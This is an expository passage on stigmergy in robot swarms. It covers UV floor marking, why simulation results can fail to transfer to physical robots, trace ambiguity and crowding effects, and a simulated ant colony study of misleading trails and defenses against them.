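Robots can do without a shared map by marking the ground. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) equipped eight small robots with ultraviolet lights that turn a specially coated floor magenta. Other robots detect the colour with a camera, and it fades in about 50 seconds. The method needs no server, but someone has to coat the floor first. Salman and colleagues note that no technology yet lets robots mark whatever environment they enter.

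A program designed one controller for all the robots in simulation by combining simple behaviours, such as moving towards a trace or stopping, so the robots did not learn from their own experience. The program gave the same coloured trace different meanings in different tasks. When the robots had to gather, a trace attracted others, and when they had to stop at a signal that only some could see, it made others stop too. These controllers worked well on the physical robots. Neural networks optimised for the same tasks often did well in simulation but failed in reality, and in one task they did worse than robots that wandered at random. A policy like S-MADRL's would also need testing on physical robots before anyone could rely on it in a real tunnel.

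Real robots would also have to measure traces accurately, as Aina and Ha assume they can. With a = 0.1, a reading 20% too high or too low makes a trace seem about two steps newer or older than it is. Even a perfect reading can be ambiguous. If each visit adds 1, a cell that one robot visited seven steps ago has a trace of about 0.48, and so does a cell that one robot visited 13 steps ago and another visited 14 steps ago.

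Crowding makes traces less informative. With the same settings, the trace in a cell that robots visit every 20 steps varies between about 0.15 and 1.14, so a robot can judge fairly well from its strength whether another has just passed. In a cell that they visit every second step, the trace varies only between 4.7 and 5.3, so a robot can see that the cell is busy but can barely tell when the last visit was.

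Hunt, Jones and Hauert (2019) observed this problem with physical robots exploring a 3×2 metre arena in *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms*. A camera tracked the robots, and a projector marked their paths with blue light for 140 seconds. With 64 robots, those that tried to avoid the marks explored 90% of the arena, while those that wandered at random explored 72%. With 324 robots, both groups explored about 97%. The marks then covered so much of the floor that robots trying to avoid them still spent 77% of their time on marked areas, compared with 79% for robots that ignored them. In simulations with 324 robots, avoiding marks was worse than ignoring them. Making the marks fade faster reduced the problem but did not remove it.

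Traces can also mislead. In the simulated ant colony in *Hacking the Colony* (2022), a few agents laid food trails that led to no food. When these agents made up 3% of the colony, they could cut the amount of food collected by a factor of 150. The other ants could defend themselves by marking such trails with a second kind of pheromone. In some cases this defense raised the amount collected 57-fold, but it could still fail when there were many misleading agents.
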